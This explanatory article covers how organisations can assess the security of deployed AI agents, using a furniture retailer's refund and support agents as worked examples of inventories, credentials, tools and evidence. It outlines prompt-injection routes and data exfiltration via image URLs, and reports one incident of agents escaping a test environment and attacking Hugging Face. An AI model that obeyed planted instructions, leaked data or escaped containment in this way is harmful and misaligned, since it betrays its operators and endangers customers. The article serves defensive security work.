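# Why security teams struggle to say whether their AI systems are secure, and what an assessment needs to know

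## What people ask when they ask whether an AI system is secure

An AI system is a machine-learning model together with the software, data, credentials and tools through which an organisation uses it. Examples include a bank's fraud detector, a shop's chatbot and a programmer's coding assistant. Securing an AI system means protecting what its owner values, such as customer records, money or a working service, from people who would use the system to steal, alter or disable them. Many newer systems are agents, in which a model repeatedly chooses actions and software carries them out. Agents now manage company files, execute financial transactions and deploy code, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). An attacker who gains influence over an agent can therefore do damage directly.

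Directors, customers, insurers and regulators have begun to ask security teams whether "our AI" is secure. Nobody can answer that until someone specifies which system, against which attacker, protecting what, by which controls, and on what evidence. An assessment is a structured judgement that specifies these five things for a named system. Vendors have not made the question clearer. The SANS Institute (2026), a security training organisation, said in a press release for a survey on the subject that every vendor at the 2026 security conferences claimed to do AI security, "and almost none of them meant the ...".

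### Who asks, and what they will decide

Directors have to decide how fast the company adopts AI and where it holds back. Guy Gecht, a board member interviewed in McKinsey's *The board's role in managing emerging AI risks*, wants companies to move quickly, with guardrails "where failure is unacceptable". A director who agrees needs to know which systems could fail unacceptably, and a single company-wide score would hide this. CPO Magazine's opinion piece *AI Risk Has an Ownership Problem* adds that directors who ask who is responsible for AI risk often get no clear name.

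An insurer decides whether to offer cover, what to charge, and which policy pays for a loss. *Security Leaders Say AI Innovation Comes First. Insurers Are Asking Questions* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Jeremiah Sahlberg of the consultancy Tevora, who says insurers are asking about rules for AI use, asset inventories and procedures for evaluating risk. Sahlberg is not a neutral source, because Tevora sells help with such things, but insurers have reason to ask for detail. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes four losses that the insurer AXA XL set out with the consultancy S-RM: a payment fraud using a deepfake, a data breach, a defective output that harms a third party, and an outage at an AI provider. Each loss involves different policies, and a company well defended against the breach could still be unprepared for the outage.

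Customers decide whether to hand over their data or connect their own systems. Regulators decide, usually after something has gone wrong, whether the organisation took reasonable care. KPMG's *Cybersecurity* (2026), a regulatory alert, suggests that US regulators could judge diligence against a draft AI profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), even though following the profile is voluntary.

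### The five parts

Evaluators of firewalls and smart cards faced the same difficulty long before AI agents were deployed. The Common Criteria's *CC:2022* (2022) is one edition of an international standard for judging the security of IT products, and a newer edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), keeps its structure. The evaluator works from a document that specifies the target and its boundary, the assets, the threats to them, the controls, and the activities that will count as evidence, and most of this applies to AI systems too.

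The boundary matters because the standard forbids presenting the evaluation of part of a product as an evaluation of the whole. A vendor who has tested a model has tested only part of an AI system. If the instructions allow several configurations, each has to meet the requirements, which is difficult to ensure for an agent whose users can add a tool in a minute.

Attackers differ widely in what they can do. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested servers that offer tools to agents, and assumed an outsider who has no login or source code but can send requests over the internet. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows the agent's source code and default settings but cannot access the machine or its files. Padilla's attacker cannot reach a tool server that runs only on a laptop. The second attacker may still be able to compromise the agent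 that calls that server, because this only requires getting some text to the model.

Padilla lists data, the server's access to internal networks, and the ability to run commands as the things that need protecting. A retailer would also need to protect its money.

The Common Criteria separate two claims about controls that people tend to confuse. A control is sufficient if it would counter the threat when working as described, and correct if it does work as described. For example, a furniture retailer might have an agent that handles refund requests by email, with a cap of £200 on any refund. The cap is sufficient if the retailer can tolerate losses of that size, and correct if the payment software enforces it. Instructing the agent never to exceed £200 is a much weaker control, because a manipulated model may ignore the instruction. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* treats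 the model as completely untrusted, on the grounds that making models resistant to manipulation seems infeasible for the foreseeable future.

A security claim needs evidence that suits it, and more testing of the wrong kind does not make up for its absence. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) gives two examples. A rule-based scanner can establish that a vulnerable version is running, but not whether the agent leaks its instructions in conversation. Similarly, one hostile prompt cannot show that a model withstands a whole family of variations.

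For the retailer, a complete question that a security team could answer might be whether a stranger who can only write to the support address can get the refund agent, as currently configured, to pay out more than £200 or disclose another customer's order. The question would also specify the protections (the cap and a database login that reads only the sender's own orders) and the evidence (the code that enforces both and a fortnight of attempted attacks).

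Under the older standard, evaluators assume that everything outside the boundary works correctly, and they do not check it. This approach suits agents poorly because the mailbox, the database login and other companies' servers can easily fall outside the boundary, and much of the harm would happen there.

### How a deployed AI system fits together

The model takes in text, images or sound and produces more of the same. In many organisations, an outside provider runs it. The ordinary software around the model, often called the harness, gathers the input, sends it to the model and acts on the reply. *AGATE* (2026), a paper on defending agents while they run, divides a deployment into three layers: the context (everything the model receives), the harness, and host assets such as files, credentials and processes. It judges security by what happens to the assets and gives no weight to a model's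 own statement that an action is safe or approved.

A chatbot's harness shows the model's reply to a person and stops. An agent's harness checks the reply for a call to a tool, which is a function that can, for example, read a database, send an email or run a command. It runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, repeating this until the model signals that it has finished. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) points out that anything a tool returns can influence the next choice of tool, and that nobody fixes in advance which tools the agent will call or with what arguments. If the agent keeps a memory between sessions, text planted in one session can keep influencing it in later ones.

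Many tools come from MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic published in November 2024. As Padilla explains, a server can run on the user's machine with that user's file access, or elsewhere as a web service. Each tool has a plain-language description, which the model reads as trusted context when choosing which tool to call.

An agent needs credentials, such as keys, tokens, passwords or certificates, to act on other systems. A static key stays valid until someone revokes it. Developers often paste one into a configuration file, and a thief who copies the file can usually use the key until its owner notices.

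An OAuth grant is a permission, given through a standard login flow, that lets one service act on a user's account in another. The user clicks "Allow" on a screen that lists the permissions requested, such as reading and sending mail, and the service receives its own token without seeing the password. The grant can remain active for years after the user stops using the service.

An agent identity is the account and credentials an agent acts under, as distinct from a person's. When an agent uses an employee's login, other systems log its actions as the employee's.

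Data enters from the user, from documents that the harness searches and pastes into the context, and from memory. It leaves through data-sharing paths, meaning any route from the system to another party, including the model provider and its suppliers. These paths can be hard to see. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) lists direct connections to a provider, resale through cloud platforms, aggregators that offer many companies' models, relays under arbitrary web addresses, and models that run locally with no outside traffic. In most agents, a user can switch between them by changing one setting.

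### One refund, step by step

A customer writes to the furniture retailer that a table arrived with a cracked leg, and asks for £180 back.

1. The harness places the email in the context, next to the retailer's instructions and the tool descriptions. Anybody in the world can send such an email, so anybody can write text that the model will read.
2. The harness searches old tickets and the refund policy, and adds what it finds. An attacker who planted text in a ticket weeks ago gets it in here.
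3. The harness sends everything to the model provider, using a static key. The customer's name and address leave the company. A thief with the key could run up the retailer's bill, and an intruder at the provider could read the traffic.
4. The model calls a tool on an MCP server to look up the order, and the server queries the database. If its login can read every order, a manipulated model can ask for every order. Whoever operates the server could also hide instructions in the tool's description or its results.
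5. The model calls the payment tool. An attacker wants this same call with another amount or another account, and the cap in the payment software limits the loss.
6. The agent confirms by email, through an OAuth grant on the support mailbox, and saves a note to memory. The mailbox offers a way out for stolen data. The note could carry planted text into the next customer's case.

The planted text in steps 1, 2 and 4 is prompt injection, which is text placed in material a model reads so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. A line of white type at the bottom of the complaint might be enough. The attack works because instructions and data reach the model in the same stream, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart.

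Other openings have little to do with the model. A stolen database login, for example, works just as well without one. For reasons like this, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* warns that treating agent security as a model problem or a prompt problem puts controls in the wrong places. How much an attacker gains depends on the agent's reach, meaning everything it could read, change or send with the credentials and tools it holds, whether or not it does so. Red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it with permission, can show that an injection succeeds, but assessors need a record of the agent's reach to work out what damage the injection would have done.

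### Built, bought, or switched on by staff

What a security team can find out depends a good deal on how the system arrived.

If the retailer built its refund agent, its developers have the code, the instructions and the configuration. They can run a scanner such as *Agent Audit* (2026), which checks Python agent code and MCP configurations for risks such as untrusted input placed directly into instructions. They cannot see inside the model provider, so they still need to ask it how long it keeps their data, who else handles that data, and when the model changes.

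If the retailer bought the agent, the vendor holds the code and has probably chosen the model provider too. The buyer has to use a contract or questionnaire to learn what a builder could look up: which model the agent uses, which suppliers receive data, and what the vendor tested and on which version. The NIST draft that KPMG had in mind, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), advises buyers to consider a supplier's trustworthiness, the transparency of its data, and its training and evaluation methods before signing. The buyer's own records should at least cover the accounts and permissions it gave the vendor.

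Some systems are shadow AI, meaning AI systems used at work without the organisation's approval or knowledge. An employee might connect a personal agent to a work mailbox, or switch on a new AI feature in software the company approved years ago. Canale and Soulis describe a first wave in which staff pasted text into chatbots in a browser, where network controls could detect it, and a second wave of agents that run on the laptop with the employee's own privileges. With shadow AI, the security team lacks more basic information: that the system exists, who runs it, through which account, and under which provider's terms. A company that finds such a system can phase it out, replace it or start managing it. Canale and Soulis observe that research on prompt injection and poisoned tools assumes that an organisation knows which agents it has.

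### Why security work starts with a list

That assumption is an old one. The NIST Cybersecurity Framework is voluntary guidance that sorts security work into functions, and its Identify function includes inventories of hardware, software and services, network data flows, suppliers' services, and data. The CIS Controls, a prioritised set of safeguards from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, begin with an inventory of devices and then one of software. The reason for these inventories is that a team that does not know about a server will not patch it, watch its logs or close its accounts when the owner leaves. An AI inventory lists the organisation's AI systems, with an owner and the needed records for each.

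An ordinary software list gives a product, a version and a machine, which is enough for patching but can be nearly useless for judging an agent. Two programmers may have the same version of a coding assistant, one connected to public documentation and the other to the live customer database, and their entries in the list will match. The difference is in the MCP settings, which Canale and Soulis say are kept in separate files in the user's profile and sometimes in a project folder. A home-made agent may not be listed at all, since a script of a few dozen lines has no installer. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and components in an AI system, is more useful, but it need not include the permissions that a customer grants later.

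Some newer schemes try to cover the gap. Zeltser's *Making Sense of Security for AI* presents a grid, made with Sounil Yu, that sets eight classes of AI asset against the NIST functions. The classes include agent identities, with their keys, permission scopes and chains of delegation, and runtime data, which covers prompts, retrieved documents and memory. Megas and colleagues are less consistent. Where an organisation uses AI for cyber defence, they want inventories to include models, APIs (the interfaces through which programs call them), keys, agents, data, integrations and permissions. For securing AI systems in general, they write that standard practice applies to the software inventory, though they concede that AI inside purchased software can be hard to identify. A thief would value the refund agent's keys as much as a defensive tool's, so the longer list seems right for both. The draft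 may still change, because NIST's project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, lists its status as reviewing comments.

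## Why no single measurement shows that an AI system is secure

With a complete inventory, a security team would know what it has to protect, but not how well the defences work. Directors would like a number for that, and people were trying to produce one long before AI agents existed. In *Why Measuring Security Is Hard*, Pfleeger and Cunningham (2010) explain that a measure would increase accountability, demonstrate compliance, and show an organisation whether its spending makes its systems more secure. The easiest numbers to collect don't help much. NIST (2010) warns that simple counts are especially hard to interpret. If antivirus software catches more viruses this month than last, attackers may have become busier, or the software may have improved.

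### What a quiet year leaves open

Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that no observation can show that a system is secure, although seeing it fail shows that it is insecure. A system with no known flaws may have none, or nobody may have found them yet. Even a year without incidents doesn't show that a system is secure, because security concerns what will happen over an indefinite future.

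Herley concludes from this that nobody can refute a claim that a particular measure is necessary for security. Such a claim means that every system that will avoid bad outcomes has the measure. To refute it, a critic would have to produce a system that lacks the measure and will still avoid bad outcomes, but nobody can observe that a system will avoid them. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but this does not refute the advice to use a longer one, because somebody might guess his tomorrow. For the same reason, nobody can refute a vendor's claim that no company is secure without an AI firewall.

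A weaker claim, that a measure improves security, is also hard to disprove. If companies with the measure suffer as many breaches as companies without it, its supporters can still explain the result. The measure may be a second line of defence, which matters only when the first fails. Attackers may have found an easier way in. Or the attack may be rare. Herley estimates that if one user in a million falls victim each year, detecting the effect of a countermeasure would take millions of users and several years. A company with forty agents is unlikely to learn much from its own breach count.

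In practice, security advice accumulates because a new attack can justify adding a measure, but no observation can justify dropping one. Nobody has a good way of ranking the measures already on the list, either. Herley gives the example of using a different password for each account, which is enough to stop a breach at one from spreading to the others. If users treat this as necessary, someone with a hundred accounts and strong passwords has to memorise 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of pi.

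### Claims that a test can refute

The argument applies to fewer claims than it first seems to. A claim that a control is sufficient is testable, because one successful attack refutes it. A claim that a measure improves security also becomes testable once someone states the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. The furniture retailer's claim that its database login reads only the sender's own orders is easy to test by using the login to request another customer's order.

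Suppose the payment software enforces the retailer's £200 cap on every refund. An attacker who persuades the agent to make fifteen refunds of £199 still gets £2,985. The cap worked as described but was not sufficient, because whoever proposed it was thinking about one refund at a time. Herley describes this as an attacker stepping outside the model. The retailer can then add a limit on the day's total and make a stronger claim about the agent's security than before. The test was therefore worth running, even though it could never have proved the agent secure.

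Herley also assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs. This is reasonable for stolen money, because the loss tends to show up in the accounts, but much less reasonable when an agent puts one customer's address into an ordinary-looking email to another customer. If nobody keeps a record of what the agent read and sent, the company may not even find out that its system is insecure.

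### Whether a proof would do better

A mathematical proof can cover cases that no tester has tried. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) uses logic to explain why security needs such a proof. Anyone can check a single case by running a program on one input for a stated number of steps and seeing whether it does something forbidden. The program is unsafe if at least one input makes it do so, and one working exploit proves this. It is safe if no input does, and no finite list of passed tests can prove that. A 1936 theorem of Alan Turing's implies that no method can certify every safe program as safe.

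Kang and Kim prove that even a very good AI attacker's failure to break a system does not show that the system is secure, in their strict sense. When an automated attacker that tries a limited number of inputs reports an exploit, it is always correct, but when it reports that there is none, it will be wrong about infinitely many programs, however cleverly it chooses what to try. They apply this to a July 2026 incident in which agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's report, the environment had passed its tests, and the agents chained together previously unknown vulnerabilities.

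However, the theorem is about all programs at once, and a particular check can be small. If the retailer's payment form accepts amounts from a penny to £10,000, a tester can try all one million of them. Kang and Kim accept a negative answer where the search has a known bound. Emails have a maximum length, so their number is also finite, but there are far too many to try. Kang and Kim's definition of assurance is also stricter than most decisions require, because it allows no degrees between having a proof and not having one. A director can sensibly prefer an agent that withstood a fortnight of skilled attacks to one that nobody has attacked.

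A proof can also miss flaws, because the real system may not match the proof's assumptions. *The HACMS program*, a paper on using proofs to eliminate exploitable bugs, describes an example. In 2011 John Regehr, who studies programming languages, reported 325 bugs in compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a machine can run. Some were in CompCert, a compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness. These bugs were in an unverified part of the compiler and in the model of the hardware, which the proof assumed were correct. In the verified middle of the compiler, Regehr's team spent about six years of processor time without finding the errors it had found in every other compiler. So the proof was very useful for the part it covered. The retailer could probably get a similar proof for the payment software. It is hard to see how it could get one for the model, because nobody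 can write down exactly which emails the model should obey.

### "No Security Meter for AI"

Herley wrote mainly about passwords and ordinary software. *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) addresses the problem for AI, and argues that maximising a score on a security benchmark is not enough. The paper comes from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a non-profit research group co-founded by the software security author Gary McGraw.

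Many security benchmarks test whether a model is good at security work, such as finding flaws in code. A model could excel at this and still follow instructions in a stranger's email. The benchmarks also have flaws; *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) concludes that security benchmarks for agents "are not yet secure".

More importantly, the institute regards security as an emergent property of a whole system. Suppose the retailer's model usually ignores planted instructions, the lookup tool returns whichever order the model requests, and the database login can read every order. Together, these allow a stranger to read other people's orders whenever the model follows a planted instruction. A reviewer who checked each one separately might pass them all, and a benchmark run on the model alone would also miss the problem.

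The institute compares AI security in 2026 to software security in 1998. Back then, the industry concentrated on buffer overflows, in which overlong input overwrites neighbouring memory, and on penetration testing, in which hired attackers try to break in. Today most security people talk about prompt injection and red teaming. Over 30 years, software security moved from testing finished products from the outside to analysing their code and reviewing their designs, and eventually to measuring what organisations do. The best-known result is the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), which McGraw helped to create in 2009. It describes what leading security teams do without prescribing practices.

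It makes sense to measure organisations, because a habit of reviewing designs affects everything a company builds, while a penetration test covers one product on one date. But Herley's problem still applies, since it is much easier to observe that a company reviews its designs than that the reviews prevent breaches. A BSIMM-style measurement is therefore evidence of effort, and somebody still has to establish how that effort affects outcomes. The institute seems to accept this, since it expects a similar approach "probably" to work for AI but still says that there will be no security meter.

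A descriptive model also needs enough good practice to describe. On the Silver Bullet Security Podcast in 2026, McGraw asked Phil Venables, formerly head of security at Google Cloud, whether an AI version was feasible yet. Venables thought the field was probably close. He said banks were in good shape because they already had teams that validate models, but few other organizations had that structure. A descriptive model built now might therefore describe banks and technology companies better than it describes furniture retailers.

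In the meantime, the institute recommends good assurance processes and "cleaning up our WHAT piles". The WHAT piles are training data. McGraw, Geer and Figueroa (2024) explain in *Why the Data Ocean Is Being Sectioned Off* that programmers write an ordinary program when they know *how* to do a task. When they know only *what* the result should be, such as "tiger" for a certain picture, they train a model on a huge pile of examples. The piles used to train large language models come mostly from the internet and contain "poison, garbage, nonsense, and noise", much of it difficult or impossible to remove.

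This is sensible advice for companies that train models, but most organisations that deploy AI cannot follow it because their provider holds the training data. As McGraw and colleagues acknowledge, a customer can only accept or refuse a black box. The retailer can at least clean up the old tickets and policy documents that its agent searches, since text planted in them can do similar harm to text planted in training data.

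### No finite set of guardrails

In April 2026, McGraw and others from security and standards bodies, including NIST, met near Washington to discuss what securing AI should involve. *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount* (Goldman, 2026) reports that even what it means to measure an AI system's security remained unsettled. Guardrails are filters and rules meant to stop a model from accepting harmful requests or producing harmful replies. Goldman paraphrases Apostol Vassilev, who supervises AI security research at NIST, as saying at the meeting that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts.

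Goldman doesn't give the argument for this claim. It must apply only to systems that remain useful, because a filter that blocks every message is perfectly robust. It means that for any set of guardrails, some prompt will get past them, but not that every attacker will find that prompt, or find it cheaply. Vassilev himself aims for an equilibrium in which new exploits are difficult and costly to find. He wants companies to keep updating their guardrails, attack their own systems, and limit the damage from the exploits that succeed.

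A security team can gather some evidence of how much effort an attack takes, for instance by recording how long skilled testers needed to get past the defenses. That evidence goes out of date when somebody publishes an easier method. A limit in the payment software stays reliable for longer because it does not depend on the wording of a prompt. Vassilev's point is therefore a strong reason to distrust a claim that rests on guardrails alone, but a much weaker reason to distrust one that rests on the agent's permissions.

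### Matching the evidence to the claim

If no single test is enough, a team needs to know which tests are relevant to which claims. *Securing the AI Agent*, by the Zhuque Lab at the Chinese technology company Tencent, proposes dividing an AI system into four layers and assigning each one the weakest class of evidence that can establish a flaw there.

| Layer | Class of evidence | Example of a flaw |
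|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as model servers and their settings | Signature: a known pattern that is visible from outside | A server exposes a configuration file to anyone who asks for it |
| Tools and protocol | Semantic: reasoning about code or descriptions | A tool's description hides instructions to the model |
| Agent behaviour | Behavioural: interaction with the running agent | A tester talks the agent into revealing its own instructions |
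| Model | Statistical: many attempts, counted | The model often complies with harmful requests in disguise |

The scheme rests on what the lab calls the evidence sufficiency principle: an assessment procedure is valid only if it can produce evidence that establishes the property being assessed. A buyer can apply this principle to a vendor's answers. If the buyer asks about database permissions and the vendor responds with the model's score on a jailbreak test, that score is the wrong kind of evidence, because the test measures how often attackers talk a model out of its safety rules.

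The lab wrote the paper to describe its own scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, and the four layers correspond to the scanner's four main methods. That is a reason to check whether each layer really matches one kind of evidence, though it doesn't make the scheme wrong. The paper itself contains exceptions. For tool servers, the scanner can read the source code, which gives semantic evidence, or call the tools on a live server and observe the results, which looks behavioural. At the infrastructure layer, 87 of the scanner's 1,443 vulnerability rules specify no version and match as soon as it recognises the product, which is rather weak evidence that this copy of the product has a flaw. The lab reasonably labels such findings "inferred" and ranks them by confidence, but they show that signature evidence is not always sufficient even in its own layer.

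The class of evidence needed seems to depend more on the claim than on the layer being tested. At the model layer, a single harmful reply disproves the claim that a model never complies with hostile prompts, but one prompt cannot show how often it does. Similarly, one leaked order proves that the refund agent can leak, but supporting a claim that it leaks in fewer than one attempt in a thousand takes thousands of attempts.

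The scheme is also designed to establish that flaws exist, while a buyer usually wants assurance that there are none. A clean infrastructure scan means only that no rule matched. The scanner starts its security score from a clean baseline and deducts points for each finding, so a product it has no rules for would presumably lose no points. Clean results at all four layers would not show that the system is secure either, because the retailer's leak came from a combination of parts that each looked acceptable.

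### Bounded claims

A security team can still give a useful answer, provided that it gives several. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* describes a suitable format, the assurance case. Each claim has to be something that a reader can judge true or false, and an argument connects it to the evidence and states the conditions and assumptions. For the refund agent, as configured on a given date, the retailer might claim that:

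- The payment software rejects any refund above £200 and stops paying once the day's refunds reach £2,000. The evidence is the code and a set of attempts to exceed both limits.
- The database login returns only orders that belong to the sender of the email. The evidence is the login's permissions and some failed attempts to read other orders. The claim assumes that nobody has forged the sender's address, which somebody should check.
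- Testers who knew the agent's instructions spent a fortnight sending it hostile emails and did not obtain another customer's data. The evidence is the log of what they tried.

Some of these claims will last longer than others. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) points out that every security claim has a lifetime, because it depends on a particular system and model of the attacker, and either may need revision. If the provider replaces the AI model, the fortnight of testing becomes weak evidence about the new one, but the payment limits still hold. If a developer gives the agent a second payment tool, the limits may no longer matter. If nobody has recorded which database login the agent uses, the retailer cannot test the second claim.

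## The records an assessment needs: data, credentials, tools and data-sharing

Claims like the retailer's can be tested only if the inventory records what data each AI system handles, what credentials it holds, which tools it can call, and who receives its data. The inventory also needs to list each system's owner and version, and the ways a stranger's text can reach the model.

The refund agent is fairly tidy, so a messier system is a better example here. Suppose the same retailer has an older agent that answers general support email. It reads everything sent to the support address, can access 200,000 customers' records through one static key, and can send email.

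An owner is a named person with the authority to change the agent's permissions or switch it off. Cloud bills and the history of code changes suggest who set the agent up, but that person may have left. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) say in *Who Governs the Machine?* that most organisations cannot answer three basic questions about their AI systems, including "Who is responsible when they cause harm?"

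The version covers the model, the instructions the retailer gave it, and the harness settings. The retailer's developers can look up the instructions and settings. The model is harder to track because a provider may replace it without changing its name, leaving the retailer's entry out of date. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, says that developers should help operators handle model changes, for instance by offering versioned interfaces. An assessor who doesn't know the version cannot tell whether last month's attack tests still apply.

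The harness configuration lists most of the sources that can bring in text from strangers, and the list grows whenever somebody connects a new source. Without the configuration, an assessor cannot tell which attackers can reach the model.

### Data

An AI system may handle training data, retrieved documents, prompts, memory and logs. For each, the entry should give the source, the sensitivity, and who can read it or write to it. Security teams are used to recording who can read data, since they worry about leaks, but with an agent it matters just as much who can write to it. The retailer's help articles contain no secrets, but any temporary worker who can edit them can plant instructions in the agent's context.

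The harness configuration shows which databases and folders the agent searches. The company's privacy register, if it is up to date, shows how sensitive they are. Whoever trained the model has most of the facts about its training data. ETSI's standard requires developers to document how they obtained public training data, because people tend to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. The standard counts anyone who adapts a model as a developer, so a retailer that trains a model further on its own support tickets is one too. The standard recommends, but does not require, that the retailer document those tickets as a source.

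Logs are easy to forget because few people think of them as part of the agent. A transcript log contains whatever customers wrote and whatever the agent looked up, and the people who can read the log may have no right to read the database. It may also contain credentials. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post about agent identities, warns that keys and tokens often sit unprotected in logs and configuration files. Zeltser and Yu, in *The AI Defense Matrix*, point out that poisoned memory survives a change of model, so the entry for memory should say when somebody last cleared it.

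A record that lists individual documents quickly goes out of date. A folder of harmless product manuals becomes sensitive when somebody saves a payroll spreadsheet in it. Recording the folder, the rule for what belongs there, and the date of the last check works better. A retailer without any such record cannot say what a leak would expose or which customers it would have to notify.

### Credentials

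For each credential, the entry should give its type, the system it gives access to, the scope the retailer granted, the scope the agent uses, its age, its owner, where copies are kept, and how to revoke it. Several departments hold these facts. The agent's developers know where they put the key. The database that accepts the key stores the key's permissions, and the database's access log shows what the agent has done with them. An OAuth grant appears in the mail service's admin console.

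The type of credential affects what a thief can do with it. NIST explains that a stolen static key works because it does not prove who is presenting it. A token that expires after ten minutes gives the thief less time. Some newer tokens work only for a caller who can also prove possession of a separate cryptographic key, so a copied token is useless on its own. Some services let customers restrict a static API key to certain operations, so NIST's description of these keys as giving broad access that nobody can narrow is too sweeping. The entry should therefore record the credential's actual scope instead of inferring it from the type.

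The difference between the permissions a credential grants and the ones the agent uses is probably the most useful fact in this part of the record, because the retailer can often remove the unused permissions without affecting anything the agent does today. Deciding which to remove takes some judgement, since the agent may need a permission only for the January returns. A key's age is a rougher guide to its risk. An old key has had more time to end up in chat messages, backups and former employees' laptops, but a year-old key that has stayed in a password vault is safer than a key created yesterday and saved in a public file.

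An agent that runs on a laptop under an employee's account may have no credential of its own to record. NIST warns that such an agent can impersonate the employee and use all of their access. In that case, the entry should name the employee's account, and the agent's access will change whenever the employee changes jobs.

Other agents exist for a few minutes and receive fresh credentials each time, so it makes more sense to record the rule for issuing the credentials than to list each one. Standards for agent identity are still unsettled. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), asks which metadata an agent's identity needs, whether that metadata should be fixed or depend on the task, and how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys.

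Keeping this record is laborious because there are so many machine identities. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite a ratio of more than 80 to each human identity in large organisations, although that includes every automated account, not just those of AI systems. But without the record, the retailer cannot say what a thief with the key could do, or how quickly it could stop them. It can revoke the key in seconds, but it may first need days to find out which other programs would stop working, and the thief has access until then.

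### Tools

A tool's entry should record what the tool does, whether that action changes anything, whether it is reversible, what limits apply, and who wrote the tool and who can alter it. An MCP server sends a list of its tools to an agent that connects, so a security team with access can connect and get the list. The agent's settings show which of those tools the model may call. For a bought agent, the vendor's documentation may be the only source.

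The number of tools alone is a poor measure of what a system can do. A tool that runs commands on a server can do nearly anything the server's account can do, but it counts the same as one that looks up opening hours. Some tools are also hard to classify as reading or changing data. A web search changes nothing at the retailer, but it sends the search terms to another company, and a manipulated model could include a customer's address in them.

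A review covers a tool as it was on the day of the review. If another company runs the MCP server, it can change the code or the description afterwards, and the agent will use the new version. The entry should therefore include a version number or a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file's contents that will almost certainly change if the file does. When another company runs the server, the retailer can hash only the descriptions it receives. ETSI requires developers to publish hashes for the model components they share, but not for tools.

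Many entries will note that a person approves the riskier actions. NIST warns that frequent requests train people to click "allow" without thinking, so the entry should give the number of requests a day and the share that the approver refuses. If an approver has accepted all of the last 2,000 requests, the approval step probably provides little control.

Tool lists become outdated faster than the other records because, in many agents, a user can add a tool without asking anyone. A team without the list can still run attack tests, but it will not know which harmful actions the testers should have tried to trigger.

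### Data-sharing

Some data leaves by agreement, as when the support agent sends each email to the model provider, whose own suppliers may store or process it. Data can also leave through any channel the agent can use, such as email, web requests or links, even if nobody intended it.

The provider's entry should record what data the retailer sends, how long the provider keeps it, whether the provider trains models on it, whether the provider's staff can read it, and which suppliers receive it. This information is in the contract, the account settings and, in many cases, a list of suppliers on the provider's website. The legal department usually has the contract and may never have spoken to the developers who chose the settings. Two accounts with the same provider can have different terms, so an employee's personal account needs its own entry.

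These entries become outdated when the provider adds a supplier or changes a default, and the only notice may be an email to whoever opened the account. If the provider suffers a breach, a retailer with an outdated entry will not know which customers the breach affects or whether it can still ask for deletion.

The tool list, mail settings and firewall rules show most of the outbound channels, but a few are easy to miss. For example, if a chat window displays images, a manipulated model can put a customer's details into the web address of an image. When the employee's browser loads the image, it sends those details to the attacker's server without a tool call.

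### The support agent's record

Filled in, the record for the support agent might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The customer support manager; the developer who built the agent has left |
| Version | The provider's default model, with no fixed version |
| Untrusted input | Every incoming email and attachment, from anyone |
| Data it can reach | 200,000 customer records (names, addresses, phone numbers, orders) and the help articles |
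| Data it leaves behind | Transcripts in the retailer's own log; nobody has set a deletion date |
| Database credential | One static key, 400 days old, in a configuration file |
| Scope granted | Read and change any customer record |
| Scope used | Looks up one customer at a time |
| Revocation | The database administrator can revoke the key; nobody has checked what else uses it |
| Mail credential | An OAuth grant to read and send mail from the support address |
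| Tools | 12 permitted actions, of which the agent used 3 in the past 90 days: look up a customer, search the help articles, send an email |
| Unused tools | 9, including exporting a list of customers, changing a delivery address and deleting an account |
| Who can alter the tools | The retailer's web team |
| Outbound channels | Email to any address |
| Model provider | Keeps transcripts for 30 days; does not train on them, under the contract |
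| The provider's suppliers | Unknown |

The agent hasn't exported a customer list in 90 days, but it still could. If a stranger's email caused the model to call the export tool, the software would carry out the call. The agent can therefore take all twelve actions, and its past behaviour is a poor guide to what an attacker could make it do.

An attacker's reach also depends on how they get in. A stranger who writes to the support address can use only the agent's tools, with whatever limits the web team built into them. A thief who copies the configuration file has the key, so they can bypass the tools and do anything the database permits. Removing the nine unused actions would restrict the stranger but not the thief. The risk of theft is a reason to narrow the key's scope or replace it.

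### Why separate lists are not enough

Much of this information may already exist at the retailer, in separate places. The database administrator has a list of keys and sees a support system with access to customer records, much like human support staff. The mail administrator sees an application that reads and sends support email. The legal department sees a provider that keeps transcripts for 30 days under an ordinary contract, and none of the three has an obvious reason to object.

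Put together, the lists show that anyone can write to a program that can export 200,000 customer records and email them to any address. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named this combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out. Many useful agents need all three. When an agent has them, an attacker can supply the instructions, have the agent fetch the data, and receive the result.

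Meta's "Rule of Two", published in October 2025, turns a similar idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. If it needs all three, it should have human supervision or another reliable check. The third property is rightly broader than Willison's, because an attacker who gets the support agent to delete accounts does harm without taking any data out.

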